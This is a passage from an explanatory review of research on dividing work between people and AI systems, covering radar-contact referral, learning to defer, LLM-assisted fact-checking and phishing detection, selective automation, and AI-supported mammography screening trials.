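A simpler rule is to refer the contacts closest to 50 per cent. In *Decision Referrals in Human-Automation Teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2021), an earlier paper without human participants, this is the best rule for a given workload if hostile and harmless contacts are equally common, both errors carry the same penalty and the operator uses her evidence as well as possible. With the unequal penalties used here, the rule can pick the wrong contact. It would refer a contact at 58 per cent before one at 40 per cent, although referring the first would reduce the penalty by only 2.30, compared with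 3.96 for the second.

### How many contacts to refer

If the number of referrals is fixed, the AI should refer the contacts with the highest indices. The team's total expected loss is the expected loss from the AI labelling the whole batch, minus the sum of the referred contacts' indices. The AI's loss on the whole batch doesn't depend on which contacts it refers, so the team's total is lowest when that sum is largest. To find the best number of referrals, the AI repeats this selection for every possible workload and picks the workload with the largest sum.

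The search is necessary because each extra referral can make the operator less accurate on all the others. In a simple model by Kaza and colleagues, the operator needs 12 seconds per contact, so she can classify ten in a two-minute round, and the system labels any others by coin toss. Suppose a batch has eight contacts at 40 per cent, four at 10 per cent and many clear-cut ones.

| | 8 referred | 10 referred | 12 referred |
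|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 87% | 87% | 81% |
| False-alarm rate | 4.6% | 4.6% | 12% |
| Saving on each contact at 40% | 3.96 | 3.96 | 3.30 |
| Saving on each contact at 10% | – | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| Total saving | 31.6 | 33.1 | 26.7 |

When the AI refers 12 contacts, each still has a positive index, but the team saves less than if the AI had referred only eight. The best choice is to refer ten and let the AI label two of the contacts at 10 per cent, even though the operator would have judged them better if she had had time.

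The coin toss causes much of this loss. For a contact with a 10 per cent chance of being hostile, a coin toss has an expected loss of 4.2, compared with 1.2 for the AI's label. Kaza and colleagues used it for convenience and note that other systems could handle unfinished contacts differently. If the operator took the contacts in order of their index, and the AI's label stood for any she did not finish, the two extra referrals would do no harm in this model.

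### Measuring accuracy under time pressure

The AI needs data on operators' accuracy at each workload to use the index, so Kaza and colleagues measured this first. Participants clicked on moving dots to see details such as speed, altitude, origin and identification response, then used the flow chart to label each one. After three practice rounds, they completed 24 two-minute rounds, six each with 6, 9, 12 and 15 contacts. The researchers estimated accuracy at the workloads in between by drawing straight lines between the measured points.

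The analysis covered only 18 of the 28 recruits, because the other ten had completed less than 55 per cent of their contacts. The excluded people were presumably those who struggled most with the workload, so the results probably overstate how accurate a typical group of recruits would be under pressure.

The 12-second model's predictions were within ten percentage points of the measured hit and false-alarm rates. Kaza and colleagues consider this close enough, but a ten-point error can change whether the operator or the AI should decide. If an operator's hit rate were 77 per cent and her false-alarm rate 14.6 per cent, referring a contact with a 10 per cent chance of being a threat would give an expected loss of 1.33, slightly more than the 1.20 if the AI decided. Contacts with a 40 per cent chance would still be well worth referring.

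### Informed and blind referral compared

The second experiment compared the rule with "blind" referral, which uses the operator's and the AI's average accuracy to decide how many contacts to refer, then picks them at random. Kaza and colleagues recruited 15 new people and analysed data from 14. They prepared 12 batches of 30 contacts and used each batch twice, once with the rule and once with blind referral, in random order.

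The AI labelled contacts with a simpler version of the operator's flow chart. The researchers had merged several of the chart's end points to make the AI deliberately weaker than an operator with enough time, which gave it a hit rate of 81 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 18 per cent. The AI's chart sorted contacts into only six groups, each with its own probability of being hostile, and every batch had five contacts from each group.

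Blind referral sent the operator seven contacts per round, or 84 in total. Informed referral rarely sent her more than nine per round, and sent between 70 and 100 in total. Her workload was therefore similar under both, but informed referral gave her contacts where she was more likely to improve on the AI's classification.

Informed referral lowered costs on average, and the difference was so consistent between participants that it would almost never arise by chance (p = 1.6 × 10⁻¹²). A p-value this small does not mean that the reduction was large. In a typical round, the AI itself labelled about three-quarters of the contacts, so most labels did not depend on the participant, which would make the results more alike from person to person.

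Kaza and colleagues also report a "worst-case" test, but it adds little. As they describe it, the test widens the gap between blind and informed referral by adding a standard deviation to the cost of blind referral and subtracting one from the cost of informed referral. A real worst case would narrow the gap by subtracting from the first and adding to the second.

Their simulations give a better idea of the size of the benefit. In each of 25 simulated settings, informed referral cost at least 15 per cent less than blind referral. A version that chose contacts in the same way but always referred the same number did almost as well. Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing the right contacts, so a navy could fix the number to keep its operators' workload steady without losing much. The simulated operators behaved exactly as the model assumes, so real savings could be smaller.

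The blind rule referred seven contacts, which also suggests that people lose accuracy sooner than the 12-second model predicts. If participants had been as accurate with ten contacts as with six, and more accurate than the AI, the rule would have referred at least ten. Given the straight-line estimates between measured workloads, the average saving per referred contact must have fallen by more than a third between six contacts and nine.

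The experiment did not include operators who reviewed all 30 contacts. They would have done badly in two minutes, but at 12 seconds per contact they would have needed only six minutes to follow the flow chart for the whole batch. If a fifth of the contacts were hostile, an operator with six minutes would have an expected loss of about 18 per batch, compared with 48 for the AI alone. The AI's flow chart was a coarser version of the operator's, so the AI had no information that she lacked, and its only advantage was speed. The experiment supports using informed referral to ration a better classifier's time, but it does not show that a team can beat an operator who has enough time.

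### Learning to defer

Computer scientists call this problem "learning to defer", a term from *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017). Learning to defer extends the older reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer at a fixed penalty per case. Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty with the expected error of the person who decides instead. An AI trained this way can decide a case itself, even when it is unsure, if the person would probably do worse.

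In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) used a close forerunner of the referral index. They ranked photographs of the eye by the doctors' expected error minus the AI's, then searched for the best share to automate. Doctors made errors on about 5.5 per cent of the photographs and the AI on about 4 per cent, but dividing the photographs between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5 per cent. Part of the gain came from the time saved when the AI handled the easy photographs, which let more doctors look at each of the others.

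The AI can also learn to classify and refer cases at the same time. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to do this from samples of an expert's past decisions. Similar ideas underlie mammogram triage and systems that share work with language models according to the models' confidence.

Most of these methods treat human accuracy as constant, according to Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their own method tracks how many cases the expert has already judged in a session and refers fewer as the expert tires. Fatigue is a different problem from the time pressure in the radar experiment, where participants could rest between rounds. The method outperformed competing methods at every level of automation, but the experts were simulated, and their accuracy followed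 the kind of fatigue curve the method was built to handle. Real operators may not tire so predictably. The sonar operators who stayed awake all night, for example, found about as many targets at the end as at the beginning.

Referred cases may also have to wait. The radar experiment presented each batch of contacts together, but real contacts arrive one after another. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), referred cases join a queue for the experts, so referring a case is less worthwhile when the experts are busy. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits how many cases each expert can receive, so the expert best suited to a case may already have reached the limit.

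### When the probabilities are wrong

The referral index depends on the AI's probabilities being calibrated, which means that about 40 per cent of the contacts it rates as 40 per cent likely to be hostile really are. If the AI is overconfident and gives a probability of 2 per cent to contacts that are hostile 10 per cent of the time, it will classify them itself instead of referring them. The expected loss per contact, based on the AI's estimate, is 0.24, but the true average is 1.20, which the operator could have reduced to 0.49.

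A change in the base rate can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the AI learned from exercises in which one contact in five was hostile, and the ship now patrols waters where only one in fifty is. A contact that the AI gives a 40 per cent chance of being hostile now has a true chance of about 5 per cent. The AI refers it because it calculates a saving of 3.96, but the real saving is about 0.19. If many contacts are like this, they will fill the operator's time. The radar experiment avoided the problem because the researchers controlled the mix of contacts and calculated the probabilities from it.

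Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, point out that badly calibrated estimates can lead to the wrong number of referrals even if they rank the cases correctly. They tested referral with a classifier that predicted whether the Columbia River would be dangerously warm for salmon on a given day. They set a penalty of 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. With a perfect reviewer, a day that the classifier called safe was therefore worth reviewing if it had more than a 1 per cent chance of being warm.

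Yu and colleagues trained a second model to predict the classifier's errors from six kinds of evidence. It ranked the errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did (an AUC of 0.889 against 0.869). But using it led to reviews on 44 per cent of days instead of 31 per cent, and raised the average cost from 0.416 to 0.567 per day. The second model was trained on only 1,195 days, which is very little data for recognising risks of around 1 per cent. The same approach beat plain confidence with six of twelve other classifiers, so the result depends on the classifier.

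Referring more cases than necessary can lower accuracy as well as waste time. As in face matching, a reviewer who judges cases afresh must be more accurate than the AI to raise the team's accuracy, and Yu and colleagues show that she must be more accurate on the referred cases specifically. For one group of referred days, the AI was already right about 93 per cent of the time, so a reviewer who was right 90 per cent of the time would have made the team less accurate. She could still have reduced the total harm from the team's errors if she caught enough of the most serious misses.

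### Unfamiliar cases

Calibration on familiar cases does not protect the team from errors on new ones. If an attacker uses a type of aircraft that the AI has never seen and that looks to it like an airliner, the AI may give the contact a 1 per cent chance of being hostile. The contact's index is then negative, so the AI classifies the contact itself instead of referring it to the operator. If the AI had only given advice, the operator would at least have looked at the contact.

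Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested several referral methods on photographs of the eye, about 3 per cent of which showed glaucoma. Some methods learned from examples when to refer, and others referred a photograph whenever a measure of the AI's uncertainty was high enough. The uncertainty measures generally worked better, but they were overconfident, with most values close to zero. On photographs with added visual noise, two of the uncertainty measures still worked, but one of the learned methods mostly referred photographs that the AI had classified correctly and failed to refer the ones it had misclassified.

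None of the AI models classified photographs from a new camera well enough for Wundram and Baumgartner to consider testing referral. Referral can help a team with a few hard cases in a familiar setting, but it is much less useful if the AI is unreliable on nearly every case.

A system can instead check whether each case resembles its training data and refer those that do not. Yu and colleagues tried this by applying their classifier to ten other river stations. The check flagged every day of data, so the system sent everything to the reviewer. This gave the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but only assuming that the reviewer never made mistakes and had unlimited time. A radar operator who can handle ten contacts in two minutes could not keep up if the check sent her all thirty.

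### When the operator finds the same cases hard

The index also assumes that the operator is as accurate on referred contacts as on others of the same class, hostile or not. More precisely, it assumes that within each class, her accuracy does not depend on the AI's evidence. This assumption is often false. In the face-matching experiments, for example, the same faces tended to be difficult for both people and the algorithm.

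Madras and colleagues give the example of an AI that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. It would normally pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the AI should decide despite its low confidence.

How much this matters depends on the AI's probability. Suppose the operator's hit rate on difficult contacts is only 65 per cent and her false-alarm rate is 20 per cent. For a contact at 40 per cent, the expected loss would then be 2.64 if she classified it, still much lower than the AI's 4.80. At that probability, the AI's expected loss is the same for either label, so anyone with some ability to tell such contacts apart will do better. But for a contact at 10 per cent, the expected loss would be 1.86 with the operator and 1.20 with the AI, so referring it would be a mistake.

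The mix of referred cases can also change how accurately people judge them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that referral methods send people a disproportionate share of whichever class was rare in training. On a set of chest X-rays where the rarer class made up 3 per cent of the training images, three methods referred about a tenth of all cases but between 38 and 48 per cent of cases in the rarer class.

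In an experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, 226 people sorted 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. They classified 72 per cent of the smooth galaxies correctly when half of the images were smooth, but only 62 per cent when nine in ten were. Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies also fell when those were the majority. This is the reverse of the usual finding that people miss rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row, but this explanation comes from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation.

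If radar operators behaved in the same way and the AI referred mostly harmless contacts, they would raise more false alarms than a test with an even mix had predicted. Hit and false-alarm rates were similar in both parts of the radar experiment, but the participants were following a flow chart, which leaves little room for hunches about what should come next. Operators who rely on their own judgement may be more easily swayed by such hunches. A navy could allow for this, and for difficulties that its operators share with the AI, by measuring the operators' accuracy on the contacts that the AI refers.

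## Language models as assistants: factual claims, phishing and intrusions

The AI in the radar experiment either labelled a contact or passed it on, and gave no reasons. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also look up sources, quote them and argue for its answer. This gives a person reviewing its work more to check, but a persuasive argument can also lead them to accept a wrong answer.

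Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested both referral and assistance for checking whether a chatbot's sentences are true, a task AI companies need done in bulk. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the study treated the majority label as correct.

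The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted attempts and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining attempts that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence. Separately, 475 people recruited online, with no particular skill in fact-checking, judged the same sentences without the AI.

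### Sharing the work by confidence

The AI was right about 87.7 per cent of the sentences and individual people about 75.1 per cent. A majority vote among the five or six people who rated each sentence was right 80.6 per cent of the time. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7 per cent for the same vote and does not explain the difference.)

Jain and colleagues then let the AI decide every sentence on which its confidence was above 62 per cent and gave people the other 280, about 15 per cent of the total. This rule is cruder than the radar experiment's referral index because it does not account for how well people do on each case, but it still raised accuracy to 89.3 per cent, higher than either the people or the AI achieved alone. Both were less accurate on the referred sentences than on the full set: the AI's accuracy fell by 27 points, to 60.5 per cent, while the human majority's fell by only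 9, to 71.3 per cent.

The researchers chose the 62 per cent threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the result may slightly overstate it. They later repeated the test with people from the same pool, who by then had more practice. Individual accuracy without the AI had risen to 82.7 per cent, and dividing the sentences between people and the AI by confidence gave 90.3 per cent. This is 2.6 points above the AI alone, which the researchers round to a 3 per cent increase. A single rater per referred sentence did nearly as well as a majority vote (89.7 per cent), so most of the benefit did not depend on having several people check each one.

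### What to show the rater

The AI's judgements are least reliable on the referred sentences, so it is unclear whether raters should see those judgements. Jain and colleagues showed different parts of the AI's output to separate groups of about 72 people, while another group worked unaided. The table gives results for the 280 referred sentences. The 45 per cent figure is an estimate calculated from the other two figures in its row.

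| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Only search results with selected quotations significantly improved overall accuracy. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts made raters much more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. Because the AI was wrong about four in ten of these sentences, the two effects nearly cancelled out. The reasoning and verdicts would have helped more on sentences where the AI was confident and usually right, but the AI could decide those alone.

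Another group of raters read the AI's arguments for both verdicts, in a short form of debate. These raters were 64.9 per cent accurate, slightly below unaided raters, though the difference could be due to chance. Jain and colleagues point out that they had not trained the AI to argue both sides and that raters had a lot to read. Offering raters double pay for high accuracy did not stop them from following the AI's wrong verdicts. Every form of help also made raters slower.

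The shared system reached 91.3 per cent accuracy with majority votes from raters who saw the quotations, two points more than with votes from unaided raters. However, the unaided raters were new to the task, while the assisted group could include people from the earlier rounds. When Jain and colleagues later compared assisted and unaided raters who were all practised, the quotations raised the system's accuracy only from 90.3 to 90.5 per cent, so practice probably explains much of the original two-point gain.

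When these practised raters saw everything the AI produced, including its confidence, their individual accuracy on the referred sentences fell from 74.1 to 70.0 per cent. The shared system's accuracy fell to 88.9 per cent, which was still above the AI's 87.7 per cent but lower than when the raters saw none of the AI's output. As people became better at the task, the AI's correct verdicts probably helped them less and its wrong ones harmed their accuracy more. A display that helps new staff may therefore need to change once they have some experience.

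### Persuasive reasons and checkable evidence

A language model's explanation is not an independent check on its answer, because the same model produces both. The explanation will usually support the answer whether or not the answer is correct. A quotation comes from another source, so it can contradict the answer it is meant to support.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly. Participants checked details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about protecting threatened animals. About 30 per cent of the details were wrong. For example, one article reported that feeding predators elsewhere had cut nest raids from 53 to 22 per cent, but the false version claimed a 35 per cent rise in breeding success. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's detail, and a third had a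 language model's explanation of why the detail was right.

Both the paragraphs and the explanations saved time. People with the paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as people with the full article, but people with explanations accepted more answers and caught fewer errors. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that explanations did more harm when the answers were complex. They had instructed the model to justify every answer, although it sometimes identified a wrong answer as wrong. An assistant instructed to look for mistakes might mislead people less.

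Short extracts can leave out important details, because the software may not retrieve the paragraph that contains them. Irons and colleagues cite earlier research in which people working from extracts were faster but missed more key information. They suggest sending people to the whole source when the answer is complicated.

Evidence can help only if people read it. In an earlier question-answering study, people opened a language model's listed sources only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes that study and reports an experiment that made the evidence easier to reach by putting it on the same screen as the claim. The 208 participants each saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, with an AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Everyone could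 click to open the two documents the AI had used.

Participants named the documents as the most useful source of information in every condition, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they had an explanation from the AI, but returned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. The more participants trusted the AI, the more they relied on its explanations rather than the documents. If this pattern holds elsewhere, people who trust an AI most are the least likely to check the evidence, although they most need to.

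The design probably encouraged some use of the AI. When Warren and colleagues tested an earlier version that asked whether each claim was true, people tended to read the documents and ignore the AI. The researchers therefore asked participants instead whether they would use the AI's prediction or do more research, and added a five-minute limit. The earlier test had only a handful of participants, but it suggests that people with good evidence and enough time may not want the AI's prediction.

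Verdicts and evidence can also work well together. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that gave citations to people reviewing requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant fails to respond. Reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate with the assistant, and they saved time. They raised fewer false alarms and showed no sign of missing more, so the gain did not come merely from objecting less readily. Citations to a legal filing are much easier to check than claims about the world, because a filing is a bounded set of documents.

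### Phishing emails and network intrusions

The assistants described so far presented fixed material. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), people could question the model in their own words. In one task, 34 people with varied backgrounds sorted emails into legitimate messages and phishing, which tries to trick readers into giving away passwords or money. In the other, 24 people trained in computer science, but with no hands-on experience of the task, looked for intrusions in network traffic records. Participants did half of each task alone and half with a model, Llama2-7B for emails and GPT-4 for traffic. Both models are now several generations old.

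Tariq and colleagues report three measures. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are attacks. Recall is the share of attacks that people flag, which is the hit rate under another name. F1 combines them so that a low value of either pulls the score down:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing: model alone | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
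| Phishing: people alone | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Phishing: people with the model | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Intrusions: model alone | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Intrusions: people alone | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Intrusions: people with the model | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

On F1, both teams did better than the people alone and the model alone, which would count as synergy. But there were only six emails and four samples of traffic, half of each attacks, and one different answer from the model would have removed the synergy in either task. The model's phishing scores are consistent with flagging all three phishing emails and two of the three legitimate ones. If it had flagged one fewer legitimate email, its F1 would have been 0.86, higher than the team's. If it had caught the one intrusion it missed, its F1 would have been 1, the highest possible score.

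The improvement over people alone is more believable for phishing, because half the participants started with the model and half without it. In the intrusion task, everyone worked alone first, so practice may explain some of the gain. Tariq and colleagues suggest that the model helped people catch more intrusions because it was instructed to treat every event as malicious unless convincingly proven otherwise. This explanation is strange because the model missed half the intrusions when it worked by itself.

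As with radar warnings and baggage alarms, precision would be much lower if attacks were rare. With equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails, the team's scores imply that it flagged about 29 per cent of the legitimate ones. If only one email in a hundred were phishing, a team with the same hit and false-alarm rates would have a precision of about 3 per cent instead of 77, which is too low for it to be put in charge of a company's inboxes.

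Wrong advice from the model led people to give up a correct answer 3 times with emails and 5 times with traffic. People switched from a wrong answer to the model's correct one 14 times in each task, and kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 8 times with emails and 6 times with traffic. On balance the advice helped, but Tariq and colleagues do not report how often people resisted wrong advice, so the counts cannot show how likely it was to mislead someone.

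People were more likely to follow the phishing model's advice when it was worded confidently. A definite phrase such as "This is a phishing email" raised the odds nearly fivefold. In several earlier experiments, people seemed to take little notice of numbers showing how confident an aid was. A confident sentence may be harder to ignore than a percentage, which is a problem if the model's tone does not match its accuracy.

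The model also gave inconclusive answers 12 per cent of the time with emails and 31 per cent with traffic, and researchers have to decide how to score them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed an older experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5 judged political headlines. ChatGPT identified 90 per cent of false headlines but was unsure about 65 per cent of true ones and called another 20 per cent of them false. Counting "unsure" as wrong gave it an accuracy of 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. That scoring makes sense if the AI has to decide alone, but "unsure" is a useful answer under referral.

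### Full automation, assistance and selective automation

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked whether people should see the AI's assessment or just take over the cases that are hard for the AI. Their participants, American adults recruited online, judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned a bonus for each correct answer. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, without internet access. It gave a probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these probabilities to match how often such statements were true.

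In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw this probability. They were right 73.5 per cent of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3 per cent, but which of the two was more accurate depended on the probability the AI gave. People were right 62 per cent of the time when that probability was 50 per cent, which amounts to a guess. They would have been right more often by copying the AI when it gave a probability below 33 or above 69 per cent.

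These results are enough to decide who should handle each statement. If the AI's probability is x, its label is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be the share of statements that people get right when they see x. The AI should decide alone whenever its chance of being right is higher than V(x). The referral index makes a similar comparison for radar contacts, but the radar operator never saw the AI's estimate, whereas V(x) includes any effect that seeing the estimate has on people's effort and judgement.

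In the second stage, about 2,000 new people tried five arrangements. The table shows four of them, along with the accuracy of the AI alone.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% |
| Assistance: people decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| Full automation | 73.3% |
| Selective automation: people decide uncertain cases without the AI's probability | 74.7% |
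| Selective automation: people decide uncertain cases and see the AI's probability | 74.9% |

About 65 per cent of the statements were true, so someone who answered "true" every time would have scored only about four points less than people working alone. People with AI assistance scored higher than people alone, and full automation scored slightly higher still. Selective automation, in which the AI decided the cases where its confidence was high and people decided the rest, beat full automation by about 1.6 points, so people did contribute something. Showing people the AI's probability on their cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

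This is not surprising, because a probability close to 50 per cent gives very little information. An AI can sometimes still help with cases that are hard for it to classify. Jain and colleagues' AI gave new raters quotations on such cases that were useful even though its verdicts were often wrong.

In the remaining arrangement, people made every decision and saw one of only three possible probabilities. They were right 72.5 per cent of the time, about as often as people who saw the exact figure.

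### Why people did not use the AI fully

Agarwal and colleagues examined whether people made too little use of the AI's probabilities because they distrusted the AI or because they trusted themselves too much. The evidence points mainly to overconfidence. When participants said that a statement was definitely false, it was true 29 per cent of the time. In the researchers' statistical model, correcting overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting neglect of the AI would have raised it by 0.1 points.

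This result depends on several assumptions about how people combine evidence, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. It also may not apply to experts. Agarwal and colleagues contrast it with an earlier study in which radiologists gave the AI too little weight but did not overrate their own evidence. If the difference is real, training amateurs to doubt themselves might help more than persuading them to trust the AI, while specialists might benefit more from learning to trust it.

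People also made less effort when the AI gave a more certain answer, spending about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI gave it a probability of 100 per cent than when it gave 50 per cent. Some of this is sensible, since people have little reason to research a question that a reliable source has already answered. The reduced effort made people's own judgements slightly less accurate overall, mainly on statements that the AI rated as almost certainly false.

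The best possible formula for combining people's own estimates with the AI's would have been right 75.3 per cent of the time, barely more than selective automation. Selective automation, the simpler rule, therefore already captured nearly all that people could add. Averaging human and machine ratings brought a clearer benefit in the face-matching study.

### As the models improve

In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. They took the new model's probabilities for 5,000 statements and, without running a new experiment with people, assumed that people would respond to a given probability as they had in 2024.

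| Predicted result | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Assistance on every statement | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Selective automation with assistance | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The gain over full automation falls from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4 (the figures in the table are rounded) because people receive fewer than a third as many statements and improve less on the AI when they do receive one. Sol without web access would still send them only 14.2 per cent of statements, so web access is not the main reason that they receive fewer.

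Giving people the final decision on every statement also works less well when the AI is more accurate. Assisted people are predicted to do slightly better than GPT-4o alone but 3.4 points worse than Sol alone, because they would overrule a much more accurate model. If an organisation kept the same review process through several generations of AI, a step that used to improve accuracy could begin to reduce it.

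People may add even less than forecast if the statements that a better AI still has trouble with are also harder for people than the ones GPT-4o had trouble with. But they may also add more, because people can improve with practice, as Jain and colleagues' raters did.

The answer key is also unreliable. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 of the statements Sol was marked wrong on and found that 12 had an incorrect or ambiguous label. If the same was true of all its apparent errors, Sol was wrong about 5 per cent of the statements rather than 14. This uncertainty is much larger than the predicted human contribution of 0.4 points, which could therefore be zero or negative. Jain and colleagues expect such problems to grow, because researchers need experts' labels to measure an AI's accuracy and may eventually struggle to tell whether the experts' judgement is better than the AI's.

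Some organisations already have people rate what an AI writes. On the social network X, volunteers and AI systems both write Community Notes, which add context to misleading posts. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a version in which a language model drafts a note, and volunteers rate it and can suggest changes. An algorithm then uses the ratings to decide whether the note counts as helpful. The paper cites early evidence that AI writers already outperform the average human writer. A draft still needs volunteers' ratings to count as helpful, but a note that seems helpful to them can still be wrong.

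## Breast cancer screening: replacing a human reader in practice

Most experiments on human-AI teams last minutes or hours, and the researchers know the right answer to every case beforehand. Breast cancer screening clinics have used AI in routine work on mammograms (breast X-rays) from hundreds of thousands of women, without knowing beforehand which women had cancer. Some trials also cut the number of people reading each mammogram from two to one or none.

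### Two readers, and where an AI can fit in

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. If a suspicion remains after any discussion between them, the clinic recalls the woman, inviting her back for tests such as ultrasound and perhaps a biopsy. Typically, six or seven in every thousand women screened turn out to have cancer.

In double reading, the second radiologist finds few extra cancers for the effort involved. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites a pooled estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, the second radiologist reads about 2,300 mammograms for each extra cancer. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so clinics have looked for ways to have AI do part of this work.

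The AI can replace the second reader and give its own opinion on every image. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and an AI found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4 per cent fewer women, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). The AI can also be an additional reader, which saves no work but may catch cancers that people missed. In a Scottish trial reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the additional AI reader found 11 cancers beyond the 106 that routine screening had found among 10,889 women.

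Under triage, the AI's estimate of each woman's risk determines whether one or two radiologists read her mammogram. In a more radical version, the AI clears low-risk mammograms by itself, so no radiologist reads them.

### MASAI: one reader instead of two

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) in southwest Sweden tested using AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. Software called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

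The radiologists could see the score from the start. If it was 8 or higher, they read the image unaided before looking at the software's marks around suspicious areas. They were told to recall every woman in the top 1 per cent for risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added the interval cancers, which were detected after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years.

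| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Hit rate ("sensitivity" in medicine) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

AI-supported reading took 44 per cent fewer readings than double reading and found 29 per cent more cancers. It also led to 83 more recalls, but a greater readiness to recall women can't alone explain the gain. About a quarter of the women recalled after double reading had cancer. At that rate, 83 more recalls would have found about 21 more cancers, whereas AI-supported reading found 76 more.

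The trial tested several changes together, so it does not show which of them helped. Removing the second radiologist from nine images in ten would normally mean missing a few cancers. The scores, the marks and the instruction about the top 1 per cent must have more than made up for that. No group had two radiologists and the software's help on every image, so it is unknown how many more cancers a second radiologist would have found.

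### When the truth arrives two years later

A biopsy can confirm a cancer within weeks, but researchers can check a clear result only by waiting to see whether a cancer appears. If they count only the cancers found at screening, they record any cancer the radiologists missed as a healthy case and mark an AI wrong for flagging it. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, found that cancer prevalence was 0.64 to 0.71 per cent in studies that counted this way and 0.71 to 1.22 per cent in studies that included interval cancers.

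Hit rates also depend on how long women are followed after screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* followed British women for 39 months and found a hit rate of 43.7 per cent for the first radiologist and 54.1 per cent for the AI. These figures are far below MASAI's, probably in large part because longer follow-up includes cancers that were tiny or absent at the time of the mammogram.

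An interval cancer is therefore not always a reading error. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which about 20 to 30 per cent of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. At that rate, a reader who spotted every such sign would have prevented only 19 to 28 of the 93 interval cancers in MASAI's double-reading group.

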